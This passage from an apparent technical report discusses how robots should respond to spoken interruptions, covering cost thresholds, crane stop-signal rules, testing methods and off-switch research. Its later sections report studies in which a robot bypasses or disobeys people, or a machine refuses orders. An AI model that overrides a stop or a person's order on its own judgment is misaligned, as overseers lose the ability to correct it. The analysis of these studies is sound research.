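Corrections help most when they come before an irreversible step. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a robot scooped nuts and other ingredients into a small bag. When people saw that it was about to pour them onto the table, they told it to change the angle of its gripper or move the bag first. A table-clearing robot could make such corrections easier by saying "throwing away the bread" and pausing briefly before it tips the basket.

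Late corrections are harder for a robot because it has more to put right. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested the effect of timing on software agents that carry out tasks on websites. The user's request changed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the task. The largest models did best when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse their earlier work, while smaller models did worse the later it came. The result for large models may not carry over to robots, since an agent can often change a form it has filled in, but a robot can't undo pouring wine.

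### How learned controllers take corrections

Thierauf and colleagues' system needs a list of facts about the world and a planner that can reason with them. Robots controlled by neural networks may have neither, so they need another way to take corrections.

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, a system that shares control of a robot arm with the user, who steers with a joystick while giving instructions in words. The arm can move in six ways and the joystick in only two, so the words determine what the joystick does. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick moves the arm along useful paths for that task. If the book doesn't line up with the shelf, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controls the tilt.

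The calculation behind this is *a* = *Bz*, where *z* is the joystick's position (two numbers) and *a* is the arm's movement (six numbers). *B* is a grid of numbers that a neural network calculates from the words and the state of the robot and its surroundings. When the user lets go of the stick, *z* is zero and so is *a*, whatever *B* contains. If the system misunderstands a correction, the arm may move in the wrong direction, but only while the user is pushing the stick.

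LILAC keeps corrections in a stack and acts on the latest one. Once the arm has carried out that correction, the user presses a button to remove it, and the joystick returns to the previous instruction. In a trial with twelve people, LILAC completed more tasks than either an earlier joystick system without corrections or a fully autonomous one. It needed only 10 to 20 demonstrations to learn a task, but it relies on a user at the joystick, which a robot that clears tables by itself doesn't have.

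*Yell At Your Robot* lets the user correct a robot by voice instead of with a joystick. An upper network chooses a short instruction about every four seconds, and a lower network turns it into movements of two arms. The user can say "stop", or the more polite "pardon", followed by a correction such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the upper network's instruction. In three tasks, with 20 trials for each evaluation, spoken corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how much of it the team counted. The team also used the corrections to retrain the upper network, which raised the robot's success rate without corrections by 15 to 45 points.

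The word "temporarily" matters for a request like "not that", because the upper network receives only a few recent camera images and has no record of what the person rejected earlier. A robot built this way could put the wine glass back, then pick it up again a few seconds later. Retraining on the correction might prevent this, but it could also teach the robot to leave wine glasses behind every night, even though the person only wanted to finish a drink. Permanent learning seems better suited to corrections like "open the gripper wider" than to ones like "leave the glass".

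In Hi Robot, Shi's team gave the upper model the user's words as well as the camera images. To train it, they cut recordings of people operating the robot into clips of single skills, each lasting one to three seconds. They showed each clip to a vision-language model and asked what a user might have said to prompt that skill. For a clip of the robot picking up lettuce, the answer could be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" This produced many examples of requests and interruptions without anyone interrupting a robot. A version trained without these invented examples ignored remarks such as "this is not trash".

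Shi and colleagues report that Hi Robot's instructions matched the user's intent over 40% more often, on average, than GPT-4o's did when it directed the same lower model. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged 20 trials per task for each. When a human expert chose the short instructions, the lower model carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining mistakes seem to come from deciding what to do rather than from moving the arm.

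These scores cover whole tasks, including table clearing with no interruption, so they don't measure how often corrections succeed or how far the arm travelled before it changed course. The paper doesn't describe a provisional stop while the upper model chooses the next instruction.

*ExpressMM*, a 2026 system for a small wheeled robot with one arm, follows a similar design. When someone gives a new instruction, GPT-5.2 receives it along with the whole conversation and the current camera view, and writes a new sequence of actions to replace the remaining ones. A vision-language-action model carries out the new sequence. Because the whole conversation is kept, an earlier "not that" is still available to the planner, though the planner has to take it into account each time it replans. The researchers evaluated the robot by asking the audience at a live demonstration for their impressions. The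 audience found its behaviour predictable and safe, but these impressions don't measure how reliably it handles corrections.

### "Not that" with no alternative

The methods above work best when the person names a replacement, and "not that" on its own doesn't name one. *DuplexAct* treats revising a response after a correction as a separate skill from asking a question after an unclear interruption. A robot that hears only "not that" may need both.

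The robot should first put the glass back, or withdraw its gripper if it hasn't picked the glass up. It should then remove the glass from the list of objects it may take and look at what remains.

| What the task still needs | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Every object cleared | Leave the glass and continue with the next object |
| One object, with one possibility left | Name it, wait a moment, then take it |
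| One object, with several possibilities left | Ask which one |
| One object, with none left | Say so and wait |

The list should be in ordinary software, outside the vision-language-action model. Li and colleagues found that one such model almost always failed on instructions with an exception until they trained it to handle them. The planner should therefore send the model "pick up the bread basket" rather than "clear the table except the glass".

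The robot also has to keep track of which glass the person rejected. If someone moves both glasses while it is paused and it can no longer tell them apart, it should leave both alone until it has asked which is which. The rejection should expire when the task ends, or earlier if the person says they have finished drinking.

If the person rejects the robot's next choice as well, they may be objecting to how it grips things or where it is taking them, or they may not want the table cleared yet. Suppose that after the first "not that", the robot estimates an 80% chance that the person wants to keep only that object and a 20% chance that they want nothing cleared. It reaches for the bread basket and hears "not that" again. If someone who wants to keep only the first object would object to a second one 10% of the time, and someone who wants nothing cleared would object 90% of the time, the chance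 that the person wants nothing cleared rises from 20% to 69%. After a third rejection, it reaches 95%. These figures are invented, but the estimate would rise quickly whenever a second objection is much more likely from someone who wants nothing cleared.

A sensible rule is to pause after the second rejection in a row. The robot should put down whatever it is holding, if it is safe to do so, and ask "Is it these things, or should I leave the table for now?" Pausing is better than aborting because the robot keeps its plan and can still clear the cutlery if the person says "just the glasses and the bread".

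## How cautious the robot should be

A robot rarely knows for certain that someone has interrupted it. It may have heard a muffled "no" from the far end of the table, or a "stop" that could have come from the television. Whether it should stop its arm depends on how likely a real interruption is and how much harm it would do by stopping needlessly or by ignoring a real one.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that someone really interrupted. If the robot stops, it makes a mistake only when nobody did, so stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

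*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and a missed interruption a penalty of 99. The threshold for stopping is then a 1% chance that someone spoke to the robot, so it should stop even when it is 98% sure that nobody did. Only the ratio matters, so penalties of 10 and 990 would give the same threshold.

If stopping is itself risky and a needless stop has a penalty of 20, the threshold rises to 20/119, or about 17%. This counts the risk only when nobody interrupted, but a hot pan can spill just as easily after a real "stop". If every stop has a penalty of 20, the robot should stop when 99*p* is more than 20, so the threshold is about 20%. Making stopping safer is usually better than accepting such a high threshold.

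The *p* in the rule is the chance that the interruption is real, not the detector's score. In the earlier example with four false alarms a day, about a third of the detected stops were real, which is enough to justify stopping under either threshold. At 13 false alarms an hour, only 2% were real, which still justifies stopping if the loss from stopping is 1, but not if it is 20.

The harm from a missed interruption also changes from one second to the next. When the robot is carrying a bread basket and nobody is within reach, missing an interruption might be only 4 times as bad as stopping needlessly, which gives a threshold of 20%. When a hand comes near the arm, the threshold should drop back to 1%. A robot with a single fixed detection threshold will therefore stop too readily in an empty kitchen or too slowly at a crowded table.

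### Comparing five actions

The robot can do more than stop or carry on. The table below gives invented penalties, in arbitrary units, for five actions it could take while carrying the wine glass to the sink.

| Action | Nobody interrupted | Halt | Pause | Abort | Step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down | 1 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Provisional stop | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
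| Abort: put the glass down and finish | 10 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct: put the glass back and carry on clearing | 8 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Aborting or correcting carries a penalty of 60 when the person wanted a halt, because either action moves the arm while someone may be under it. The provisional stop carries a penalty of 2 when the person wanted an abort or a correction, because the person then has to wait or answer a question.

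To find the expected cost of an action, the robot multiplies each number in the action's row by the chance of that column and adds the results. The chances in the next table are also invented, and they follow the column order above. In each row, the best choice is the action with the lowest expected cost.

| What the robot heard | Chances (%) | Continue | Slow down | Provisional stop | Abort | Correct |
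|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No", from the television's corner | 99, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| A faint "no" during table talk | 93, 2, 1, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| A muffled "no" from someone facing the robot | 60, 5, 5, 10, 20 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| "No, not that, the basket" | 1, 1, 1, 2, 95 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

After the muffled "no", the provisional stop is clearly the best action, even though the robot estimates that probably nobody interrupted. No entry in its row is higher than 3, while every other action's row has an entry of at least 40. When several readings are still possible, a reversible action that does little harm is usually the best choice. Stopping also gives the person time to say more, which may change the situation from the third row to the fourth.

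Once the person has named the basket, correcting the step has a lower expected loss than stopping provisionally to ask. But a small increase in the chance that the person wants a halt can reverse this. If that chance rises from 1% to 3% and the chance that they want a correction falls to 93%, the expected loss is 2.1 for correcting and 1.9 for stopping. So a hand near the glass should be enough reason for the robot to keep its arm still, even if the person's sentence was clear.

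Slowing down is the best response only when there is weak evidence that someone wants the robot to stop. It suits a robot that hears conversation at the table all evening, because guests may hardly notice the change in speed, and a slower arm will have moved less if the next word is "stop".

### Three positions on when to stop

The simplest policy is to stop on any plausible interjection. Xiao and Cossovich do this for "stop" and "pause", which halt their wheelchair-mounted arm without interpretation. A person can object before collision sensors respond, since those react only once the arm has touched something or exceeded a limit. A rule without interpretation is also easier to test, because the team doesn't have to predict how a language model will interpret each sentence.

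Others think the robot should first interpret the words in context. In *Interruption Handling for Robots*, a web page about their talking robot, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that a conversation becomes fragile if the robot always gives way and rigid if it always ignores people. Ignoring every interruption would have been the right response to only 27.03% of them, and always giving way did less well than working out why people had interrupted. People tended to feel less included and less satisfied with the discussion when the robot handled more interruptions badly (a correlation of −0.43). But one participant wanted the robot always to give way, saying, "My speech should take precedence over anything it says."

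Liu and colleagues' humanoid also interprets first, so that it can answer a question without putting down its work. This makes sense when most of what people say to the robot is conversation, but the arm keeps moving while the model interprets the words. Cao and colleagues' percentages can count every error equally because a needless pause in a conversation is about as bad as a needless interruption, but when an arm is moving, some errors are much worse than others.

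Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask when a machine should refuse an order outright. They accept that machines exist to carry out people's wishes, but think machines should also be able to make the right decision on their own. Because machines make mistakes too, people should sometimes be able to reject a refusal. That is hard to arrange when the machine refuses a stop command, because the person's only way to reject the refusal may be to say "stop" again.

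A compromise is for the robot to pause first and then work out what the person meant. CoBot, the service robot described in *ExpressMM*, worked roughly this way. Cao and colleagues argue for interpretation, but their robot also does this when it hears its name or "stop".

The costs in the table favour this third position for a robot arm. For the first half second, it is the same as stopping on any plausible interjection. After that, the robot interprets what it heard, so it can work out that "stop, that's plenty" was about the wine and go back to work. It still needs the cost rule to decide what counts as plausible, because a robot that stopped provisionally for every syllable would never finish its task.

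### What needless stops cost

Needless stops waste time. If each one takes 20 seconds, a robot with one false alarm every two hours loses only 10 seconds an hour. At 13 false alarms an hour, it loses more than four minutes. At 100 an hour, a rate that most of Lin and colleagues' detectors exceeded near recorded speech, it would stand still more than half the time. A needless stop can also be dangerous, such as when a humanoid is in mid-step.

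A less obvious problem with too much caution is its effect on the people who live with the robot. People tend to take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. According to *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), most research on operators' trust in robots identifies reliability and predictability as key factors. A robot that freezes because of a word on the radio is likely to seem unreliable and unpredictable.

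There seems to be little direct evidence on how needless stops affect people's trust in a robot. The nearest experiment is probably in *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), which measured the trust of 252 people before and after a robot corrected its mistakes, based on the idea that a prompt correction restores trust. But those mistakes were wrong actions, regions, poses or spatial relations, not needless stops. It would be reasonable to expect a quick recovery and a short explanation, such as "I thought I heard 'stop'", to help after a needless stop too, but this has to be tested.

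The effect on trust could change the threshold a great deal. Suppose that one needless stop in 10,000 annoys a household so much that it turns off the voice stop for a year, and that the robot then misses 700 real interruptions, each with a penalty of 99. This adds 700 × 99 / 10,000, or about 7, to the penalty for every needless stop, so C_FP rises from 1 to about 8 and the threshold from 1% to about 7%. At four needless stops a day, the household has about a 14% chance each year of turning the voice stop off, so a robot that is too cautious can end up less safe.

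People could also get into the habit of releasing the robot without looking. Someone who has said "carry on" after twenty pointless stops may say it again when the twenty-first is needed because a child's hand is under the robot's arm. This is another reason to put the resume button close to the arm.

*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* argues that designers should consider users' preferences about safety as well as about how the robot does its task. A household could then choose how readily its robot stops for a faint "no". But the robot needs a minimum level of caution that the household can't lower, because a guest who reaches across the table never agreed to the household's choice. It would be safer to let people adjust only how the robot responds to unclear words when nobody is within reach, and to keep its response to a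 clear "stop" fixed.

### Anyone can stop a crane

OSHA's *Operation* (2012), a regulation from the US workplace safety agency (29 CFR 1926.1417), requires crane operators on construction sites to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". When OSHA issued the rule in 2010, it explained that anyone on the site may see a hazard that the operator can't see or doesn't recognise, and that an immediate stop may be the only way to prevent an accident.

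Under California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices*, a crane operator takes signals only from the appointed signaller but obeys a stop signal from anyone. The federal rules on signalling, reproduced by FindLaw, also allow only one person to signal at a time, except that anyone who notices a safety problem must give the stop signal to the operator or the signaller. If the operator loses contact with the signaller, the operator must safely stop any work that depends on signals. A robot could similarly slow down or stop when its microphone fails or the room gets too loud for it to hear "stop".

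Restarting takes more care than stopping. Operators with a safety concern of their own can refuse to handle loads until a qualified person has determined that it is safe to continue. One commenter worried that operators might abuse this power, and OSHA answered that they can use it only when they believe in good faith that there may be a safety problem. If the qualified person finds that there was never any danger, the stop was a false positive, but the operator was still right to stop.

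OSHA's reason for obeying anyone applies equally to a delivery robot on a pavement, because a passer-by may see a cyclist coming up behind the robot, where its cameras have a poor view. But the pavement lacks three other features of a building site.

The first condition is control over who is present. Justice Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) make this condition explicit for motorised equipment that moves materials, whose operator must obey an emergency stop signal from anyone to whom the employer has granted access to the workplace. Anyone can use a pavement, and a stranger who stops a robot there for fun does not risk losing a job.

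Crane signals are also much clearer than speech. In OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*, "stop" is one arm held out to the side, palm down, and swung back and forth, while "emergency stop" is the same movement with both arms. An operator who sees either signal doesn't have to work out whether the person was talking to a friend.

A crane operator is a person and can usually tell a worker's signal from a voice on the radio. The crane rule applies once the operator has recognised a signal, but recognising one is often the hard part for a robot.

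Stopping can still be justified when most shouts are pranks. Suppose that 19 of every 20 people who shout "stop" at a delivery robot are joking. The chance that a shout is serious is then 5%, still well above the 1% threshold. But a group of teenagers could keep the robot in one place all evening, so a stranger's "stop" should have limited effect once the robot has stopped. A remote operator could look through the cameras and release the robot if the way is clear. If the shouting continues, the operator could have the robot leave very slowly, since a missed interruption does less harm at low speed.

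A powered wheelchair needs different treatment because a person is sitting in it. If any stranger can stop the chair and only a remote operator can release it, a thief or a bully can trap the user with one word. The chair should still brake when someone shouts, because the user may not have seen a kerb, but the user should be able to release it at once.

### What the off-switch game proves

The law requires crane operators to obey a signal to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a person and a robot to study whether a robot that is trying to do what is best for the person would have any reason to let that person stop it.

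The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action's value to the person may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's only goal is to maximise value for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to them.

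Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that taking the wine glass to the sink is worth 10 to the person, and a 20% chance that it is worth −30 because they are still drinking. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the robot takes the glass only when doing so helps, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for them, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot benefits from letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

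The result weakens when people make mistakes. The next table continues the example with a second robot that is certain the action is worth 10.

| How often the person decides correctly | Value of waiting, unsure robot | Value of waiting, certain robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 9 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5 |
| Value of acting at once | 2.0 | 10 |

The unsure robot should wait as long as the person is right more than about 57% of the time. The certain robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect person, and loses if the person makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a robot that believes it knows exactly what someone wants has a reason to ignore them unless they are perfectly rational.

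For a robot whose belief about the value follows a bell curve, they work out exactly how much better waiting is than the next best choice:

Δ = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *μ* is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and *σ*² measures how uncertain that estimate is. *R* measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, so it is zero for someone who decides at random. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is the better choice when the first term is larger, which means the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend on what is good for them.

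The paper's example of someone the robot shouldn't defer to is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. It is clear that the car should drive safely to preschool, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason. At the dinner table, stopping when a toddler says "stop!" delays the robot by a few seconds, so it might as well obey.

A robot designed to be less sure than the evidence warrants will wait more often but do less for the person, and this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, a table-clearing robot that asked about every fork would be very easy to stop, but it wouldn't help much with clearing the table.

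### What changes when the signal is a word

The game assumes the robot knows whether the person has pressed the switch. Speech is less reliable, but ordinary mishearing doesn't change the result. If the person decides correctly 90% of the time and the robot understands the decision correctly 95% of the time, the outcome is right about 86% of the time. That is still far above the 57% required in the wine-glass example.

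Silence is a bigger problem. In the game, a person who doesn't press the switch has looked at the plan and approved it, but someone at dinner who says nothing may never have noticed the robot's arm.

The game also has only two outcomes, going ahead and switching off, but "no, not that" has four readings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes both assumptions a little by replacing the button with a more general "shutdown request" and making the desirable response depend on the circumstances.

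Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as making mistakes mostly when little is at stake, as do Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In the 2025 model, people choose almost at random between two options they value about equally, but reliably pick the better one when the difference is large. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that a robot must be uncertain about what the person values if it is to leave its off switch alone. They also criticise an earlier model for treating an irrational person as one who deliberately picks the worst option.

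Frightened people may not fit this pattern, because panic can make them worse at choosing when the stakes are highest. Someone who sees the glass tipping might shout "left!" and mean right. The robot can fairly safely obey a panicked "stop", since stopping seldom makes things worse, but it should double-check a shouted correction.

Another assumption is that the person knows at least as much as the robot. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that the robot's best policy sometimes bypasses even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants a computer assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion program is old or modern.

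| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best by approving on version 2 and refusing on version 1, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits for approval only with the modern one, the average rises to 1.75, because the old program can do little harm.

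Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more can backfire. In some cases, an assistant defers less when the person is better informed, when the assistant is less well informed, or when communication between them is limited. A robot that can say only a few words before it moves has a similar communication limit. It might see a hot dish behind the glass, conclude that the person who said "stop" hasn't seen it, and keep going. That could occasionally be the right choice, but a robot with a faulty camera would reason the same way, and the person couldn't tell the two cases apart.

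One option is to make obedience a fixed priority instead of something the robot has to work out. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that ranks goals in a strict order and doesn't need the robot to be uncertain about people's preferences. No gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If obeying a halt ranks above clearing the table, the robot stops even if it is sure that the glass is empty.

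### When robots should disobey

A person usually gives a robot many orders, and the robot can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something it considers better. The person knows what they care about but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot has to infer what they care about from the orders so far.

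Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of these orders does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. People therefore lose something when a robot always obeys, and in the long run those who give worse orders lose more.

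All this depends on the robot having the right list of things that people care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose lists were missing items disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose lists had irrelevant extra items obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

A robot's list of what people care about might cover only breakages, spills and time. If someone says "not that" as the robot clears away a chipped old glass that belonged to their grandmother, nothing on the list explains why anyone would want to keep it. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes the glass anyway. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order that its list can't explain.

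They suggest a way for the robot to detect when its list is missing something. The robot estimates which preferences would make the person's orders most likely, which should lead it to follow almost any first order. It obeys for a while, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led to the action the person ordered. If the actions differ too often, something is probably missing from the list, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when items were missing, and just as well when none were.

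Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better. In their simulations, though, robots never mishear an order, and every order names one action. A robot told "no, not that" can't simply obey, because it first has to decide what the person means. Until it does, holding still is the closest it can get to obedience.

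Misunderstanding a remark can also corrupt what the robot learns. If the robot is reaching for a glass and takes "not that" as an order when the speaker meant a bottle of wine, it gets false evidence that the person wants the glass left alone. After enough of these errors, it may start to discount real orders that contradict them. The robot can stop when it is unsure whether a remark was an order, but it should not learn from the remark until the person confirms what they meant.

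## Testing whether it works

The cost rule depends on how often a detected interruption is real, and people who live with a robot will want to know how often it ignores them. A team has to measure both rates on its own robot and should report five results separately.

| Measure | How to count it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interruptions | Share of real interruptions after which the robot doesn't brake by a set deadline | Counting a success because the robot obeyed the second "stop" |
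| False alarms | Needless stops per hour of normal use | Measuring them in a quiet laboratory |
| Time to standstill | From the start of the word to the last movement of any joint | Reporting only the average |
| Readings | A table of what people wanted against what the robot chose | Reducing the table to one percentage |
| Success after resuming | Share of interrupted tasks that end as the person wanted | Checking only that the robot started moving again |

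The deadline matters because an arm that stops after hitting someone's hand has failed. *DuplexAct* sets no deadline, so a speech model passes even if it falls silent late. A robot test should also check that the arm stays still until someone releases it from the stop.

*DuplexLedger* (2026), another test of speech agents, reports the median delay before stopping, the 90th percentile (nine in ten stops are at least this fast) and the share of stops within 0.8 seconds. It excludes samples with no measurable stop. If a robot test did the same, a robot that ignored half of all commands could still have an excellent median, so the test should report the number of misses along with the delay.

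Whether a robot succeeds after resuming depends on when the team checks. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) changes the instruction partway through simulated tasks and checks whether the robot meets the new goal at any point, for ten observations in a row, and at the end. If the new goal is to put a wine glass back, a robot that does so and then picks it up again could pass the first two checks but would fail the last.

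### What a single score hides

Suppose a team tests a table-clearing robot on 200 interruptions and gets these invented results.

| What the person wanted | Robot chose halt | Pause | Abort | Step correction | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Pause | 1 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abort | 0 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Step correction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 118 | 1 |

The robot chose correctly 188 times, for an accuracy of 94%. But it got only 4 of the 10 halts right, and in five of the other six, the arm moved when someone wanted it still. Those five cases account for 340 of the total penalty of 364, using the earlier penalties for the wine glass and counting a pause or halt as a provisional stop. A robot that got every halt right and 12 step corrections wrong would have the same accuracy. Accuracy also leaves out false alarms here, because the table has no row for the hours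 when nobody interrupted.

Published results can hide weaknesses in the same way. In one part of the navigation test by Liu and colleagues, their model completed more tasks than a rival (51.7% against 49.6%) but did worse on the first task after resuming (49.0% against 56.1%).

A success rate can also rise while the robot becomes more dangerous. Jiang and colleagues tested a short script that opened the gripper and moved the arm back before the model, π0.5, followed its new instruction. The script raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 38%, but it sometimes moved objects that should have stayed put. At a dinner table, a robot running this script could drop a wine glass and still reach the new goal.

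A test that counts only successful stops would give full marks to a robot that never moves. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tested real robots on matching scenes, some with an object already in the right place and others where the robot had to move it. The robots succeeded in 75% to 95% of the first kind but only 5% to 15% of the second. A test of interruptions needs similar pairs, with one case where the robot should stop and one where it should carry on.

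### What a perfect score proves

Even an unreliable robot can pass a short test by luck. Suppose it misses a share *m* of interruptions, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the chance of the next. It catches each interruption with probability 1 − *m*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

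(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20, as for Xiao and Cossovich's arm | 14% |
| 30, as for the VITA-E humanoid | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When *m* is small, *n* is about 3/*m*, because taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss. If the robot misses once, the team needs about 475 trials to support the same claim. The team should choose the number of trials in advance, because if it starts again after each miss, it will eventually get a perfect run.

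The formula works for delays too. After 20 stops, the team can be 95% confident that at least 86% of future stops will be no slower than the slowest one it saw.

The calculation for false alarms is slightly different because they can happen at any moment. Suppose they occur at a rate of *r* an hour during a test of *T* hours. If the test is divided into *k* very short slices, each has about an *rT*/*k* chance of containing a false alarm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *rT*/*k*)ᵏ, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the slices get shorter. Setting this to 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3, so *T* is about 3/*r*. Showing that the rate is below one false alarm in 10 hours (*r* = 0.1) therefore takes a test of about 30 hours if no false alarms occur, or about 47 hours if one does.

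Both rules assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. Suppose a detector never recognises "stop" from one person in 20 and always recognises it from everyone else, so its true miss rate is 5%. A test with 10 speakers has a 60% chance of including none of the people it misses. If that happens and each speaker says "stop" 30 times, the team gets 300 successes and wrongly concludes that the miss rate is below 1%. The team would need 59 speakers for a 95% chance of including at least one person the detector misses.

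Sangchai and colleagues took this into account when three people each read 30 task commands to their robot arm. Average accuracy was 97.9%, with a 95% interval from 91.9% to 100% because they treated each person as one observation. False alarms also cluster. One police drama could cause ten in an evening, so the 30 hours should cover many evenings in several homes.

### Building the test set

Each interrupting word needs examples of all four readings. An English set for the dinner table could start with these.

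| Word | Halt | Pause | Abort | Step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | "Stop!" with a hand under the arm | "Stop a minute, I need the salt" | "Stop, it's clean enough" | "Stop, take the basket first" |
| "Wait" | "Wait!" as the glass tips | "Wait, the phone's ringing" | "Wait, leave it all, I'll do it" | "Wait, the other one" |
| "No" | "No!" as a child grabs the arm | "No, not yet" | "No, leave the table alone" | "No, the basket" |
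| "Not that" | "Not that!" as the arm nears a lit candle | "Not that now, she's making a speech" | "Not that again, just finish" | "Not that, the basket" |

The set should also include the words on their own, with only the situation to show what the person wants. Live participants should get a situation, such as "that glass is yours and you're still drinking", rather than a script, so that they choose their own words. Afterwards they can say what they wanted. If the intention is still unclear, two people should label it independently, as two team members did for every interruption in Cao and colleagues' study.

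The team then varies the conditions.

| Condition | What to include |
|---|---|
| Voice | Calm, quiet and shouted speech |
| Speakers | Adults, children, and people with different accents or speech impairments |
| Languages | Every language that people use near the robot, with polite and regional forms |
| Noise | Motors at several speeds, a running tap, music, and the robot's own voice |
| Bystander talk | "Stop, that's plenty" to someone pouring wine, and speech from a television |
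| Ordinary sentences | "I missed my bus stop", "I know", "don't stop", and *para mí* |
| Phase of the task | Before moving, reaching, gripping, carrying, releasing, asking a question, and resuming |
| Unsafe places to freeze | Pouring wine, carrying a hot pan, a humanoid in mid-step, a half-lifted patient, and a gripper closed on a finger |

For the last row, the robot passes if it reaches the safe end state that the planner chose, even if another response would stop it sooner. To test this safely, the team can use cold water in the pan, a weighted dummy for the patient, a foam finger, and a harness for the humanoid. Tests of halts need similar precautions, such as a foam hand under the arm instead of a child's.

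The tests should include separate pairs of commands to check how the robot handles differences in wording. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) tests whether a robot keeps its decision when only the wording changes and revises it when the meaning changes. For interruptions, "stop there" and "hold it there" should have the same effect, while "don't stop there" should have a different one.

Timing can change the result as much as wording. In *DeRail*, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the instruction changed at step 10 of a simulated task, but only 34.4% when it changed at step 25. A fixed delay is a poor way to time an interruption, because the robot may be further along in one trial than in another. *MotorMind* (2026) instead ties the change to what the robot is physically doing, changing the instruction as it approaches an object, for example, or after it has lifted it. On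 a real arm, a loudspeaker could play a recorded "stop" when the gripper closes.

Each movement also needs a trial in which nobody speaks, because an arm that is still after "stop" may have been about to come to rest anyway. For corrections, the team should also run a trial that gives the corrected instruction from the start, to check that the robot can do that task.

Sixteen combinations of word and reading, two voices, three noise levels and five phases make 480 conditions. Running 300 trials of each would take 144,000 trials, so the team can instead run a few trials of most conditions and save the full 300 for cases where a miss could injure someone, such as a shouted "stop" with a hand near the arm. Recordings make detection tests much faster, since playing one every ten seconds gets through 300 in 50 minutes. The recordings should be of people actually shouting over the noise, and the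 team still needs a smaller number of live trials to check that the arm stops.

### What published tests leave out

| Test | Type of interruption | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
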